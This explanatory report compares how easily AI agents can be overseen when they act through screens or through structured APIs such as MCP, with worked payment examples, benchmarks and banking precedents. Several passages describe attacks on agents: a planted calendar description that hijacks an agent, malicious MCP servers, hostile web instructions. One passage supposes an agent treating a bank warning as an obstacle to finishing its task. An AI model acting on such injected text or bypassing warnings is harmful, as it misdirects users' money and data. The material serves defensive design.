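Recordings remove the time pressure. A reviewer can pause, go back, and look first at the moments when the agent changed something. She can see that the shop's pop-up suggested an address without the flat number and that the agent accepted it. Even a detailed log of structured calls might contain only the shortened address, with nothing to show why the flat number is missing.

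The supervisor still can't see text that only the agent received, or whether the server stored what the page confirmed. But when an error began with something visible, a series of screenshots is probably the easiest evidence for a non-specialist to understand.

Those screenshots also contain much that is unrelated to the error. To change one address, the agent opens an account page that may show the customer's name, her recent orders and the last digits of her card. If it looks for a delivery note in her messages, it also captures messages from friends who never agreed to use an agent. Many agents already send such images to a company's servers. Keeping them for review means storing them for weeks or months.

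*GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) tests whether software can find and hide the private parts of such images. The benchmark contains 241 agent runs on Android phones and PCs, with 4,080 screenshots in total. People marked each private item and recorded its category, its level of risk and whether the agent needed it for the task. The researchers then asked eight models to do the same.

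| Average result | Android | PC |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly judged whether a screenshot contained anything private | 89.0% | 63.3% |
| Private items found, with roughly the right text and position | 52.9% | 13.5% |
| Items found and given the right category, risk and necessity | 8.8% | 0.6% |

The middle row matters most for storing recordings safely. Knowing that a screenshot contains something private is enough to delete the whole image, but hiding only the private parts requires finding them. The models found about half of them on phones and fewer than one in seven on PCs, where office agents work. The scoring was fairly strict about position, so some items counted as missed may have been partly covered, but a half-covered account number is still a leak. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to desktop screens, which hold more text and often show several private items at once.

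Hiding private details before the model sees them would protect the user earlier, if the agent could still do its job. Wang and colleagues had models make plans from original and altered screenshots, then had GPT-5 score how closely the two plans agreed on a scale from 0 to 4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most consistent. On Android, the best scores came close to 3.0, the researchers' passing mark, while results on PCs were worse. This part of the test used recorded runs, so the scores measure how similar the plans were, not how many tasks an agent would finish.

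Blacking out private details creates a further problem for the reviewer, though not for the agent, because those details may be the evidence. In the address change, the customer's home address is the most private item on the page, but a reviewer has to read it to see that the flat number is missing. Software could leave such items readable in the recording and hide the rest, but it would have to judge which private details the task involved. The models in the benchmark were better at this judgement than at assigning a category, but only for the items they had found.

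Firms can avoid part of the problem by recording less. The runs in GUIGuard-Bench averaged 17 screenshots, which a reviewer could look through in under a minute at three seconds each. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls on OSWorld 2.0, which would take about 16 minutes to review at that pace if each call produced a screenshot. Keeping only the images from just before and after each change would save the reviewer time and expose less of the customer's private information. But if an error began when the agent misread an earlier page, the reviewer would no longer have the image of that page. A firm could keep the full recording on the user's computer for a few days and delete it unless somebody reports a problem, but this works only for errors that people notice quickly.

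## Do structured APIs make agents easier to oversee?

Suppose a small company wants an agent to pay a supplier's emailed PDF invoice for 1,250 euros. If the bank offers a payment API, the agent sends one call with the amount, the currency, the supplier's name and account number, and the invoice number. Otherwise, it opens the bank's website in the bookkeeper's browser, clicks "New transfer", types the same details into a form, and presses "Confirm" on the review page. The money reaches the same account either way, but the bookkeeper and the company's software can check different things before and after the payment.

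### One invoice through both interfaces

Under the company's rules, the agent may pay only suppliers on an approved list, send at most 2,000 euros at a time, and pay each invoice only once. With an API call, the company's software can check each rule by comparing values before it sends the call, and the bank can repeat some of these checks. If a fraudster has changed the account number on the PDF, it won't match the number on the approved list, and the payment stops.

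When an agent uses a graphical interface, an automated check has to predict the effect of its clicks and keystrokes. Typing "1.250" means 1,250 euros on a German banking page but may mean 1.25 euros on an English one, and the "Confirm" button looks the same whatever the form contains. The check could read the review page before allowing the final click, which should work until the bank redesigns that page. API calls can also contain unit errors. If the API takes amounts in cents, an agent that enters 1250 to pay a supplier 1,250 euros will pay only 12.50, but an automated check can catch this by comparing the call with the invoice total.

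The company still has some protection when the agent uses the screen, because many banks let business customers cap the payments from each login or require a second person's approval. These controls apply to an agent as they do to an employee, and they may matter more than the choice of interface. With either interface, the company needs a daily limit as well as a cap on single payments, because ten payments of 1,250 euros would each pass the 2,000-euro rule but add up to 12,500 euros.

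An API call takes a fraction of a second, so the bookkeeper can't watch it happen and can intervene only if the harness holds the call and asks for her approval. The harness can fill in the approval request from the call itself instead of relying on the agent's description of what it is about to do. If the agent has confused two suppliers, the request shows the wrong supplier's name, and she can catch the mistake.

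On the screen, the bookkeeper can watch the form fill up over a minute or so and see anything the bank adds. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before a transfer and warn the payer if they don't match. The website can show this warning just before the final button. An API can return it as data, but the bookkeeper sees it only if the agent or the harness passes it on.

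The bank's record of the API payment can identify the agent's credential, the operation, the exact values and the result. If the agent pays by clicking through the bank's interface instead, the record looks as if the bookkeeper made the payment. Neither record includes the PDF, the email it came with or anything else that persuaded the agent to pay.

| Part of oversight | API call | Click sequence | Missing from both |
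|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Rules can compare payee, account number and amount with approved values | Rules must read the page correctly, though the bank's caps still apply | Whether the invoice is genuine |
| Sight and interruption | Software can hold the call and show its exact contents | A person can see the form and the bank's warnings, if she is looking | Hidden text that misled the agent earlier |
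| Reconstruction | The bank can record the agent's credential, the operation and the values | The bank records a customer's payment, and screenshots can show the pages | Why the agent accepted the invoice |

A fake invoice from a supplier already on the list would produce a valid API call. Accounts departments guard against this by matching each invoice with a purchase order and a delivery note, and software can do the same if it can read both records. Zhu and Cai recommend separating what the model proposes, what the harness allows and what the service authorises. Here, the agent would propose the payment, the company's software would match it with the purchase order and the approved list, and the bank would check that the credential permits the payment. An API makes that separation easier to build, but somebody still has to write the rules and keep the records they depend on.

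### The permission model of MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the most widely used structured way for agents to connect to services. A bank or an accounting service, for example, can run an MCP server that gives the agent a list of named tools and the inputs each one takes. The current version came out on 28 July 2026. The project behind MCP reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An unknown share of these downloads is automated, so the figure doesn't measure how many people use MCP. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), Claude's directory lists over 950 servers.

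A server can limit an agent through scopes. Suppose the company's accounting service lets the agent read invoices but not pay them. When the agent tries to pay, the server refuses and names the scope it needs. The harness can then ask the bookkeeper to grant that scope, so she can decide before any money moves. The resulting token, which the agent presents with each call, works only with that server. A server may also set the required scope based on the details of the call. For example, it could require an additional scope for payments above 1,000 euros.

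These protections depend on how people set the server up. The Model Context Protocol makes authorisation optional. A server on the user's machine should take its credentials from that machine's environment, a common source of ambient authority. If a remote server doesn't tell the client which scopes it needs, the client should request every scope on the server's published list, which the developer is supposed to keep to a minimum. The client should also request new scopes on top of the old ones, so permissions tend to accumulate until somebody withdraws them.

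The Model Context Protocol's rules for tools use "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Servers must validate inputs, control access and limit how often a client can call a tool. But the measures that help people oversee the agent are mostly recommendations to the client. The client should show the user a call's inputs before sending it, ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and log tool use for audit, but it can conform to the standard without doing any of these.

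The July version made one of these measures easier for services to build. A server can now respond to a call with a request for more input, and the client then sends the call again with the user's answer. Inian Parameshwaran of Supabase, a database company, said his firm wanted this so that its tools could check with the user before creating a project that costs money or running a query that deletes data. A bank could use it to pass on its warning about a mismatched name. The bank would still depend on the client to put the question to a person and not let the model answer.

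Companies can also place a gateway, a checkpoint for network traffic, between their agents and outside services. In the new version, the tool's name is in a header, a label on the outside of the request, so a gateway can block every payment tool without reading the rest. A server can have some other inputs copied into headers too, but not decimal numbers, so an amount would have to be written as 125000 cents rather than 1250.00 euros. Developers shouldn't copy anything sensitive into headers, because every system that handles the request along the way can read them.

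Every request also includes the name of the client software that sent it. The software supplies this name itself, as a browser does with its user-agent string, so the token is better evidence of who made a payment. Even imperfect identification can be informative, though. Austin Parker of honeycomb.io, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, said agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service each month.

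### AppFunctions and Android's screen fallback

AppFunctions brings the same idea to phones. A developer declares a function, such as creating a task or a calendar event, and Android adds it to an index that assistants can search. The function runs on the phone. In May, *Top AI on Android updates for building intelligent experiences* (Shi, 2026) described AppFunctions as an experimental preview, and Google's developer pages still label it beta. It requires Android 16 or later. Developers can test it in their own apps, but they have to join a separate preview programme to publish functions for Gemini. A few integrations are already available to the public, including one Google described that lets Gemini search the Samsung Gallery app on the Galaxy S26 for pictures of the user's cat.

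According to Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*, only authorised system assistants can call functions in other apps, so an agent the user downloaded can't. This restriction makes the system easier to police, and it also gives Google and phone manufacturers a good deal of control over who competes.

Android's structured API is less helpful for attribution. Such an API can identify the caller, and until now Android has told apps which assistant was calling their functions. But according to Google's *android.app.appfunctions*, Google has chosen to leave the field with the caller's name empty from the Android version code-named Cinnamon Bun onward. Google advises developers to make their functions behave the same for every caller, and hiding the name encourages that. However, a banking app that offered a payment function could no longer record which assistant had requested a payment, or refuse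 requests from one that had made mistakes before.

Android itself may keep a record of agent activity. Google promised in *Android's Agentic Future* that the phone's Privacy Dashboard would soon show which assistants had been active in the last 24 hours and which apps they had used. Android Authority has since found an empty page for listing agents in a test version of Android 17. A 24-hour record would help only users who notice a problem within a day, so it would be too short for a bookkeeper who finds a wrong payment at the end of the month.

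If an app offers no suitable function, the assistant can use Android's Computer Control framework to operate the app's screen. According to Google's *Android Computer Control*, only assistants that the manufacturer installed on the phone can do this. The assistant requests a session covering up to six apps, and the phone allows only one session at a time. Android asks the user for permission the first time the assistant tries to use an app. Android then runs the app on a virtual display, where the assistant works from screenshots. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* still describes the framework as "upcoming" for developers, although Gemini has been operating selected apps in a public beta.

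In Google's system, the structured route allows narrower limits, but the screen route gives the user more to watch. If she lets the assistant use her banking app's screen, the permission covers the whole app, though Google has designed Gemini to ask before purchases. The bank could instead publish a single function for paying saved suppliers and leave out everything else. With the screen route, the user gets the live view and a notification that she can't dismiss while Gemini is working.

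### WebMCP in the browser

WebMCP is a proposal for combining some of the benefits of structured APIs and visible interfaces. A website declares its tools inside the page the user has open, and an agent in the user's browser calls them. On a bank's website, the agent would call a tool for making a transfer instead of finding the right boxes on a form, and the user would see the page change. According to Google (2026), tools run visibly so that people can trust that a task went as expected, and a site can ask for confirmation before a sensitive action.

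The proposal is further from release than MCP. W3C Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* is a draft, not a web standard, and is not on the standards track. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* records approval for a trial in Chrome versions 149 to 156, which websites can sign up to join. W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), notes from a group that reviews web proposals, describes Mozilla as interested and WebKit, the team behind Safari's browser engine, as negative.

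*Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, on hidde.blog, quotes WebKit's objection that an agent still has to choose a tool by its name and description, which nobody can verify. WebMCP's own draft says there is "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior". WebKit would rather have developers fix the labels in the page, which would also help people who use screen readers. A button's label can also mislead, but the user can see it, whereas only the agent receives a tool's description.

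WebMCP doesn't restrict the permissions that come with the user's login. The page is already open in the user's session, and an agent that can't find a tool may still be able to click the page's buttons and links. Google (2026) advises agent developers to restrict their agents to websites relevant to the task, and to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or label clearly indicates otherwise.

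Structured tools can also expose gaps in a company's rules. InfoQ (2026) points out that a user may have access to a page without having authority under the business rule behind it, and that human judgement has often hidden the difference. Suppose the company's software lets the bookkeeper approve any invoice, but everyone in the office knows the owner signs off anything above 1,000 euros. The bookkeeper would ask the owner about an invoice for 1,250 euros. An agent with an "approve invoice" tool and permission to use it would have no reason to ask unless someone had told it about the limit.

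### Trials of both interfaces on the same tasks

Zhang and colleagues expected API agents to be faster and more reliable than screen-driven ones, and trials mostly support this. In *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025), Steiner, Peeters and Bizer built four simulated online shops and gave agents the same tasks through different interfaces, from product searches to checkout. Agents that browsed the ordinary pages averaged 0.67 on a measure that combines finding the right products with avoiding wrong ones. Agents using the other interfaces, including MCP, averaged between 0.75 and 0.77. They also took an average of 50 to 62 seconds per task, compared with 291 for browsing, and processed 47,000 to 140,000 tokens of text, compared with about 241,000.

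The time and cost savings are much larger than the gain in accuracy. A company that pays hundreds of invoices would care about both, but only better accuracy reduces the number of mistakes someone has to find.

*Beyond Browsing* (Song et al., 2024) compared agents on WebArena, a set of tasks on websites built to resemble real ones. Agents that called APIs did better than agents that only browsed. Agents that could do either did best, completing 38.9% of the tasks, over 24 percentage points more than browsing alone. Today's models would do far better with either interface, so the ranking is more useful than the percentages, though the ranking may have changed too.

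The advantage seems to depend on the model. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) added MCP tools to the desktop tasks of the OSWorld benchmark. The success rate of OpenAI's o3, limited to 15 steps, rose from 8.3% to 20.4%, while that of Claude 4 Sonnet, with 50 steps, rose only from 40.1% to 43.3%. Agents often ignored the tools, and the highest rate of tool use was 36.3%. A company that adds an API to make its agents easier to check can't assume that they will use it unless it also blocks their access to the graphical interface.

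Typed calls don't make an agent consistent, either. Zhu and Cai discuss τ-bench, in which agents use tools to serve simulated retail and airline customers. The test checks the final state of the database. Agents were much less likely to complete a task on every one of several attempts than on a single attempt. An agent that pays the right supplier in a demonstration may therefore pay the wrong one when it gets the same invoice again.

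These studies measured completed tasks, time and cost, but none tested whether a supervisor caught more errors with one interface, stopped them sooner or explained them better afterwards. A company could test this fairly cheaply. It could plant wrong payees and amounts in a batch of invoices, have the same agent process them through both interfaces, and ask some bookkeepers to approve paused API calls while others watch the agent's screen. Until someone publishes results of this kind, the case that APIs make oversight easier rests on how they work and on experience elsewhere.

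### What happened when banks replaced screen scraping

The closest precedent comes from personal finance. For years, budgeting apps usually found out what their customers spent through screen scraping. A customer gave the app her bank password, and the app logged in as her and copied the numbers from the pages. The app only needed to read transactions, but the password often let it do much more. The bank had trouble telling the app from the customer. To cut off one app, she had to change her password, which cut off all the others too.

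Bank APIs with revocable consent replaced some of this. The customer approves access on the bank's site, the app gets a credential for particular data or payments, and she can withdraw that access without changing her password. How well these APIs worked depended heavily on who had to build them and who paid for them.

The European Union's second Payment Services Directive, which has applied since 2018, lets licensed firms read payment accounts and start payments with the customer's consent. The firms must identify themselves to the bank, but the bank can't require them to sign a contract first. Under the directive's detailed security rules, which have applied since September 2019, the customer's approval of most electronic payments must be tied to a specific amount and payee. A code generated to pay one supplier 1,250 euros can't be used to send 5,000 euros to someone else. This check is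 stronger than a typical approval prompt for an agent, because the bank enforces the link between the approval and the payment.

The European rules let a licensed firm use a customer's online banking pages in some circumstances if the bank's API failed, but the firm still had to identify itself. European lawmakers thus treated identification and the interface as separate matters, a distinction on which Amazon and Perplexity have not agreed.

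The results were mixed. The directive didn't prescribe a single API standard, and when the European Commission reviewed it in 2023, it found recurring problems with the quality of banks' interfaces. The Commission proposed new rules that would, among other things, give customers a dashboard for seeing and withdrawing the permissions they had granted. EU negotiators reached provisional agreement on the rules in November 2025.

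Britain was more prescriptive. In 2017 the Competition and Markets Authority ordered the nine largest banks to build APIs to a common standard and to pay for the body that maintained it. That body, Open Banking Limited, counted more than 15 million users by July 2025. Britain also developed variable recurring payments, in which the customer sets a maximum for each payment and for each period, and a firm can make payments within those limits without asking each time. The first use that banks had to support was moving money between a customer's own accounts. This arrangement would also suit an agent that pays suppliers, since it enforces limits on each payment and on the daily or monthly total.

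A well-protected API can go largely unused, as happened with Australia's Consumer Data Right. The scheme reached banking in 2020, with strict accreditation for firms that receive data and detailed rules on consent. A 2024 review commissioned by the Australian Banking Association found that only 0.31% of bank customers had an active data-sharing arrangement at the end of 2023, although the industry had spent about 1.5 billion Australian dollars. The banks had reason to stress that cost. Screen scraping had remained legal, and many firms kept using it because it was easier. Efforts to move agents from screens to APIs could meet the same problem.

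In the United States, banks and data companies had begun moving to APIs by private contract before any rule required it. Section 1033 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act gives customers a right to their financial data, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule to implement this in October 2024. The rule would have required banks to provide, free of charge, an API that didn't use the customer's password. A Kentucky bank and two banking associations sued immediately. Under new leadership, the CFPB asked the court to strike down the rule, then decided to rewrite it instead. In October 2025 the court barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until it had finished the rewrite. Customers still had a legal right to their data, but there was no enforceable rule on how banks had to provide it or whether they could charge for access.

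JPMorgan Chase had meanwhile told data companies that it intended to charge them. Financial technology firms complained that fees would let a bank decide which competitors could afford to serve its customers. According to an internal JPMorgan memo reported by CNBC, data companies made 1.89 billion requests to the bank's systems in June 2025, and customers had prompted only 13% of them. Plaid, one of those companies, replied that customers had authorised the access and that updating accounts while they were away was standard practice, for instance to warn them about overdrafts. In November 2025, JPMorgan announced paid agreements with the companies responsible for nearly all of this traffic.

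Both sides of that argument apply to agents. The bank had better oversight because the data companies used an identifiable channel, which let it count the requests and roughly tell which ones customers had prompted. It then used the same channel to charge for access. An agent could also produce a lot of background traffic from one old consent because agents, as the Agentic AI Foundation points out, can keep working across several systems long after the user's initial request.

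The experience in finance supports the claim that APIs can give customers narrower, revocable permissions, but it also suggests that the companies that own the data won't offer this access on fair terms without pressure. It is weaker evidence about errors, because a budgeting app reads the same fields every day, while an agent decides what to do next. The figures on users and requests also don't show whether customers understood their permissions or caught more mistakes.

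### Misleading descriptions and tools that do more than they claim

A typed call shows what the agent asked a tool to do, but the tool may do something else. To help with this, MCP lets developers label a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or in contact with outside systems, and a client can use the labels to decide when to ask the user. If a tool has no labels, the client should assume the riskiest case. But the labels are only hints, and Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges that a server labelled read-only can still delete the user's files. In March 2026, no MCP client showed the labels in its approval prompts, and most clients trusted any installed server.

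Users may not be able to tell from a structured call everything the server will do. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that an unofficial MCP server for sending email had worked normally for its first fifteen versions before an update made it copy every message to an outsider. A user who approved each email would have seen the right recipient and the right text, because the extra copy was added in the server's code, where neither the user nor the agent would normally look. A screen-driven agent that used the official website would have avoided that server.

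MCP servers built by honest developers can also put data at risk. In June 2025 Asana, which makes project management software, took its MCP server offline after finding a bug that could have shown one customer's data to another. Users' own permissions and approval prompts could not have prevented this, because the fault was on the server.

Combining tools adds a risk that no single label can describe. The March post discusses what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent can read private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send information out. An agent that reads supplier emails, looks up bank details and sends messages has all three. Researchers have demonstrated an attack that began with a description planted in a calendar event and combined a calendar server with a tool for running code. Each call in such an attack can look ordinary. A client could require approval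 for outgoing messages once the agent has read untrusted text, but it would have to track the whole session. Google (2026) suggests that websites label untrusted content in WebMCP, and warns that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model itself.

Scopes can also be wider than anyone intended. Anthropic lets a company's administrator authorise a connector once, after which employees get access through the groups they already belong to. This is convenient and lets the company withdraw access in one place. But the bookkeeper may never see a consent screen, and if the administrator allowed payments because one department needed them, her agent could have that permission without her knowing.

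### Fast calls and missing warnings

Speed is probably the most practical disadvantage of an API for a human supervisor. Suppose an agent has misread a supplier list and starts paying 200 invoices of 1,250 euros each. At one API call a second, it sends 250,000 euros in less than three and a half minutes. At one minute per payment on the screen, the same mistake takes more than three hours, and someone may notice after the first few payments. The screen's slowness limits the damage, although nobody designed it as a safeguard.

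A service can restore that limit deliberately. MCP requires servers to limit how often a client can call their tools, but the developer chooses the number and may set it to prevent overloaded computers rather than mistaken payments. The company would do better to hold each batch of payments until a person has seen the total and the list of payees. Checking all 200 invoices at half a minute each would take the bookkeeper an hour and forty minutes. She could save most of that time by having software approve the payments that match a purchase order and a known account, and reading only the rest. Automatic approval of this kind is much easier with typed calls than with clicks.

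The warnings a company has built into its screens are harder to replace. A customer on a bank's transfer page may see warnings that she has never paid this account before, that the name doesn't match, or that criminals often pose as suppliers with new bank details. The bank may have added each one after customers lost money. An API built for accounting software may return only a payment number and a status, on the assumption that the software's users have already checked the payment. Even a developer who wants to include the warnings may have little room for them. InfoQ reports that developers should keep a WebMCP tool's output, including the result, to 1,500 characters.

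An agent might treat a warning as an obstacle to finishing the task, so a person needs to see the warning too. If the payee's name doesn't match the account, a bank could make its API refuse the payment until a person confirms it in the bank's app, on a device the agent can't operate. The bookkeeper would then see the same warning whether the agent used the API or clicked through the form.

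## Does an agent's authority matter more than its interface?

The company in the last example paid its invoice through either an API or the bank's website, but many agents in 2026 would use several interfaces for the same job. One might fetch the supplier's email through a connector, run a short script to read the PDF, and click through the bank's form because the bank has no API. If the company's rule covers only API payments, it won't apply to this one. People who put authority first would base the rule on the effect, in this case money leaving the account, so that it applies however the agent pays.

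### Several routes in one task

Chen and colleagues describe large differences between using clicks and using shell commands. A shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system, can do the work of many clicks. It is often easier to log, but a single mistake can do more damage. One command can delete 3,000 photographs at once, while deleting them by hand takes a while. A click that confirms the deletion can be just as serious.

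Two ways of operating the same screen may need different checks. With OpenAI's computer tool, the model returns a list of clicks and keystrokes, and the developer's software can accept or refuse each one. If the model returns a script instead, the environment that runs it has to enforce the developer's rules, and a check written for single clicks may no longer work.

Anthropic's Cowork lets Claude act through routes with very different limits. According to Anthropic, Cowork tasks run in a temporary environment on its servers that can't reach the user's home or company network, and Claude can open only the local folders she has connected. But Claude operates her screen without a sandbox. If she connects one folder and also lets Claude use an app that can open other files, the folder setting no longer determines what Claude can read. An agent can do whatever any of its routes allows, so restricting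 one route may not reduce its authority.

### The same permission by every route

In their October 2026 paper, Zhu and Wang consider an agent that is allowed to give someone read access to one software repository. The settings window may have a check that an equivalent command lacks. Even if both follow the same policy, their defaults may differ, so an approval given for the window may not describe what the command would do. The repository's name might also refer to something else by the time the agent acts. And two permitted steps, such as reading a confidential document and messaging an outsider, can together disclose something that nobody agreed to disclose.

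Zhu and Wang's system first translates each request into a common description of its effect. The description has ten fields, including who is acting, what the operation is, what it affects, who receives the result and how much is involved. The policy is applied to this description and not to the interface, so the same effect in the same circumstances gets the same decision whichever interface the agent uses.

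The approval is valid for only one route. An agent that switches from the window to the command has to request a new approval, because the command may fill in details differently. The system checks the circumstances again just before the change takes effect. It reports success only when it has a receipt from the service that made the change. If the receipt is missing, the system records the outcome as indeterminate, and somebody has to find out what happened before the agent tries again. Each task keeps one identifier across all routes, so a payment made through the API can't be repeated on the website.

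Zhu and Wang compared their full system with partial versions on 1,732 scenarios. The evaluation covered 12 kinds of action, such as deleting a document or granting access, each through five routes: graphical interface, command line, API, script and MCP.

| Checks in place | Scenarios handled correctly |
|---|---|
| Graphical interface only | 576 (33.3%) |
| Changed circumstances and unknown routes only | 672 (38.8%) |
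| One shared policy for all routes | 1,440 (83.1%) |
| Full system | 1,732 (100%) |

The first row overstates how well the check on the graphical interface worked. Of the 576 scenarios it handled correctly, 480 involved allowed actions, which a system with no checks would also have handled correctly. It caught only 96 of the 1,156 scenarios that called for a refusal. The shared policy did much better, but it missed all 292 scenarios in which the agent changed routes after approval, the circumstances changed, or permitted steps combined into a forbidden result.

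Zhu and Wang wrote both the system and the scenarios, and no AI agent took part. The perfect score therefore means that the system follows its own design, and the 33.3% can't be used to estimate how often a single check fails in practice. They have also kept the code and data private, so others can't yet repeat the test. The comparison is still useful as a worked example of how a shared policy leaves gaps unless something also tracks the route, the circumstances and the earlier steps.

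The guarantee covers only the routes that the system's operators have listed. The test version tracks only one kind of combination, a confidential document followed by an outside message. Information that travels through the clipboard, a screenshot or a shared file would need further rules. Listing every route on an ordinary desktop would take a long time.

### How much an ordinary desktop allows

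*TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, May 2026) compared what a desktop makes available with what an agent used on OSWorld tasks. The desktop offered over 100,000 files and more than 400 system calls, which are requests a program makes to the operating system, for instance to open a file or connect to a network. The agent used a tiny fraction of the files and roughly a quarter of the calls.

People who did the same tasks also used only a small part of what was available. Most employees hold far more authority than they need on a given day, and their employers rely on them not to use the excess. It is harder to rely on an agent in this way, because it may obey a hostile instruction on a web page.

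The number of files an agent can open probably matters more for safety than the number of system calls it can make. An agent limited to a hundred system calls can still do harm, because saving a letter and overwriting it with nonsense use much the same calls. But an agent writing a letter doesn't need the user's tax returns, and if it can't open them, nobody can trick it into sending them. Huang and colleagues measured benchmark tasks, so a computer that someone has used for ten years may expose much more, including accounts the user has forgotten are still logged in.

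Huang and colleagues' system, TClone, records which resources an application uses while a person operates it, then limits an agent in that application to the same resources. This works less well when agents run scripts and automation tools that people don't use. Huang and colleagues leave installing software and changing system settings to separate rules because these tasks need such broad and irregular access.

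### Ways to reduce authority, and their costs

Giving the agent its own account on the computer keeps its files and actions separate from the user's. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a Windows preview that does this and gives the agent a separate desktop, so the user can keep working while it runs. The agent starts without access to the user's files, and she shares them with it by the folder. If she gives it access to Documents to edit one letter, it can read and change everything there. The account also identifies the agent only on that computer, so it doesn't identify the agent to an online shop where it logs in with her password.

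Running the agent on a separate machine limits the damage further. Huang and colleagues point out that a cloud desktop protects the user's own PC but requires her to move her data to a provider, while a second computer costs money and lacks the work she has open. Similarly, each login she adds to an isolated browser makes it more useful but also more dangerous.

Spending limits, like the bank's caps on the bookkeeper's payments, work with any interface. Suppose an agent makes 200 purchases a year, averaging 40 euros, and 2% of them are wrong. Those four wrong purchases would total 160 euros, so an API that halved the error rate would save the user 80 euros a year. A monthly limit of 800 euros would prevent none of the four mistakes. But if an outsider took control of the agent, the limit would hold the month's loss to 800 euros, even if the user had 5,000 in the account. In this example,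 the interface mainly affects how often small errors happen, and the agent's authority determines how bad the worst case is. The drawback of the limit is that the agent can't replace a broken washing machine in a month when most of the 800 euros has already been spent.

Another approach is to let the agent make only changes that the user can undo. TClone copies the user's whole working environment, including open programs, and the agent works in the copy. The user then keeps or discards the result. Copying used to be too slow for this. When Huang and colleagues used conventional virtual machines, the AI model accounted for less than half of the running time, largely because the copying took so long. TClone finished tasks up to 1.9 times as fast.

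Rolling back the computer can't take back an email or a payment. After a payment, it may even cause a new error, because the user's spreadsheet will show the bill as unpaid and the agent might pay it again. Huang and colleagues suggest restricting the copy's network access, holding outgoing actions for later release, or requiring approval. Holding an email for an hour gives the user time to stop it but slows the conversation.

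The usual safeguard for irreversible actions is to have the user confirm them. In its guide, OpenAI asks developers to keep users in control of purchases, destructive changes and data transmission. It counts typing sensitive information into a form as transmission, even if the agent hasn't submitted the form. An agent that needs confirmation can't finish the job unattended, and the safeguard works only if users read what they approve.

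### What vendors provide by default

OpenAI gives its personal agents, called dots, some of these limits from the start. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each dot has its own computer and works in the apps the user connects. The user can set custom rules, and a separate check runs before a dot acts.

Purchases have stricter controls. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a way for agents to pay without access to the card details, with a security check on every purchase. The rollout began in November with US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. According to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026), the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves the purchase with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. This check is much harder for an agent to complete by itself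 than a "Confirm" button, because the agent has no fingerprint. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. If they stop approving each purchase, they will need a spending limit more than they do now.

OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says that agents that companies set up in ChatGPT need human approval by default before they change anything, although whoever builds the agent can alter this. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes a similar default for Mistral's agent, Work, which asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system.

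Anthropic's defaults for screen control are coarser. Users have to turn the feature on, and it isn't available on Team and Enterprise plans. Anthropic blocks some sensitive apps by default, including trading and cryptocurrency platforms. It also trains Claude to avoid transferring funds or deleting files, but warns users not to treat this training as a substitute for blocking an app. It advises users to keep Claude away from banking, healthcare and government apps, so by that advice the bookkeeper shouldn't let Claude pay the invoice on the bank's website.

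Microsoft leaves its separate agent accounts off by default. Only an administrator can turn them on, and the setting applies to everyone who uses the PC. In the preview as of December 2025, Windows asked for consent when an agent requested access to files in Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures or Videos. The user could always allow access, be asked each time, or never allow it. An agent could still open any app installed for all users, unless someone had restricted access.

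### When the screen is the only handle

Most of these limits apply to a computer, a folder, an app or a sum of money, but users often want finer limits. Suppose a customer wants an agent to download her phone bills but not change her contract. Her single login to the phone company's website allows both. A separate Windows account doesn't help, since the agent still has to log in to the site as her. An isolated browser and a list of permitted websites don't help either, because both tasks are on the same site. TClone's measurements can't distinguish the tasks, as reading a bill and cancelling a contract need much the same files and system calls.

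Anthropic's classification of Claude's tools groups clicking on the screen with deleting a file and running a command, as actions that can change something. This is prudent, but most clicks only open a menu or a page, and an agent that asked before each one would be impractical. Anthropic therefore asks for permission app by app. Mistral's connector, by contrast, has a named operation for sending email, so Mistral can ask before an email goes out.

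Zhu and Wang's system runs into the same problem. They have to make every route resemble an API before they can give the same effect the same permission by every route. The graphical route in their tests accepts only registered forms with typed fields, so somebody has to establish beforehand what each form does. The system does not try to interpret pixels. They also recommend either limiting shell access to restricted, typed operations or keeping it outside the system.

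The authority-first view therefore ends up close to the API-first view, at least for anyone who wants to allow one action in an app and forbid another. But the agent may not need to call an API. Some accounting programs let the owner create a user who can enter invoices but not pay them. An agent logged in as that user can click anywhere, and the server will still reject the payment. The limit works because the service enforces it and can distinguish payments from other actions. An API credential with a narrow scope can impose the same limit.

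The phone company's customer has neither a restricted login nor an API. She can download the bills herself, or let the agent do it and accept that it could also change her contract. If the company later offers an API for bills, her agent will have less authority only if she also takes away its access to the website. The agent could then no longer help with anything the API leaves out, such as reporting a fault or ordering a new SIM card. If she lets it keep using the website as a fallback, it may make fewer mistakes with her bills, but it can still cancel her contract.
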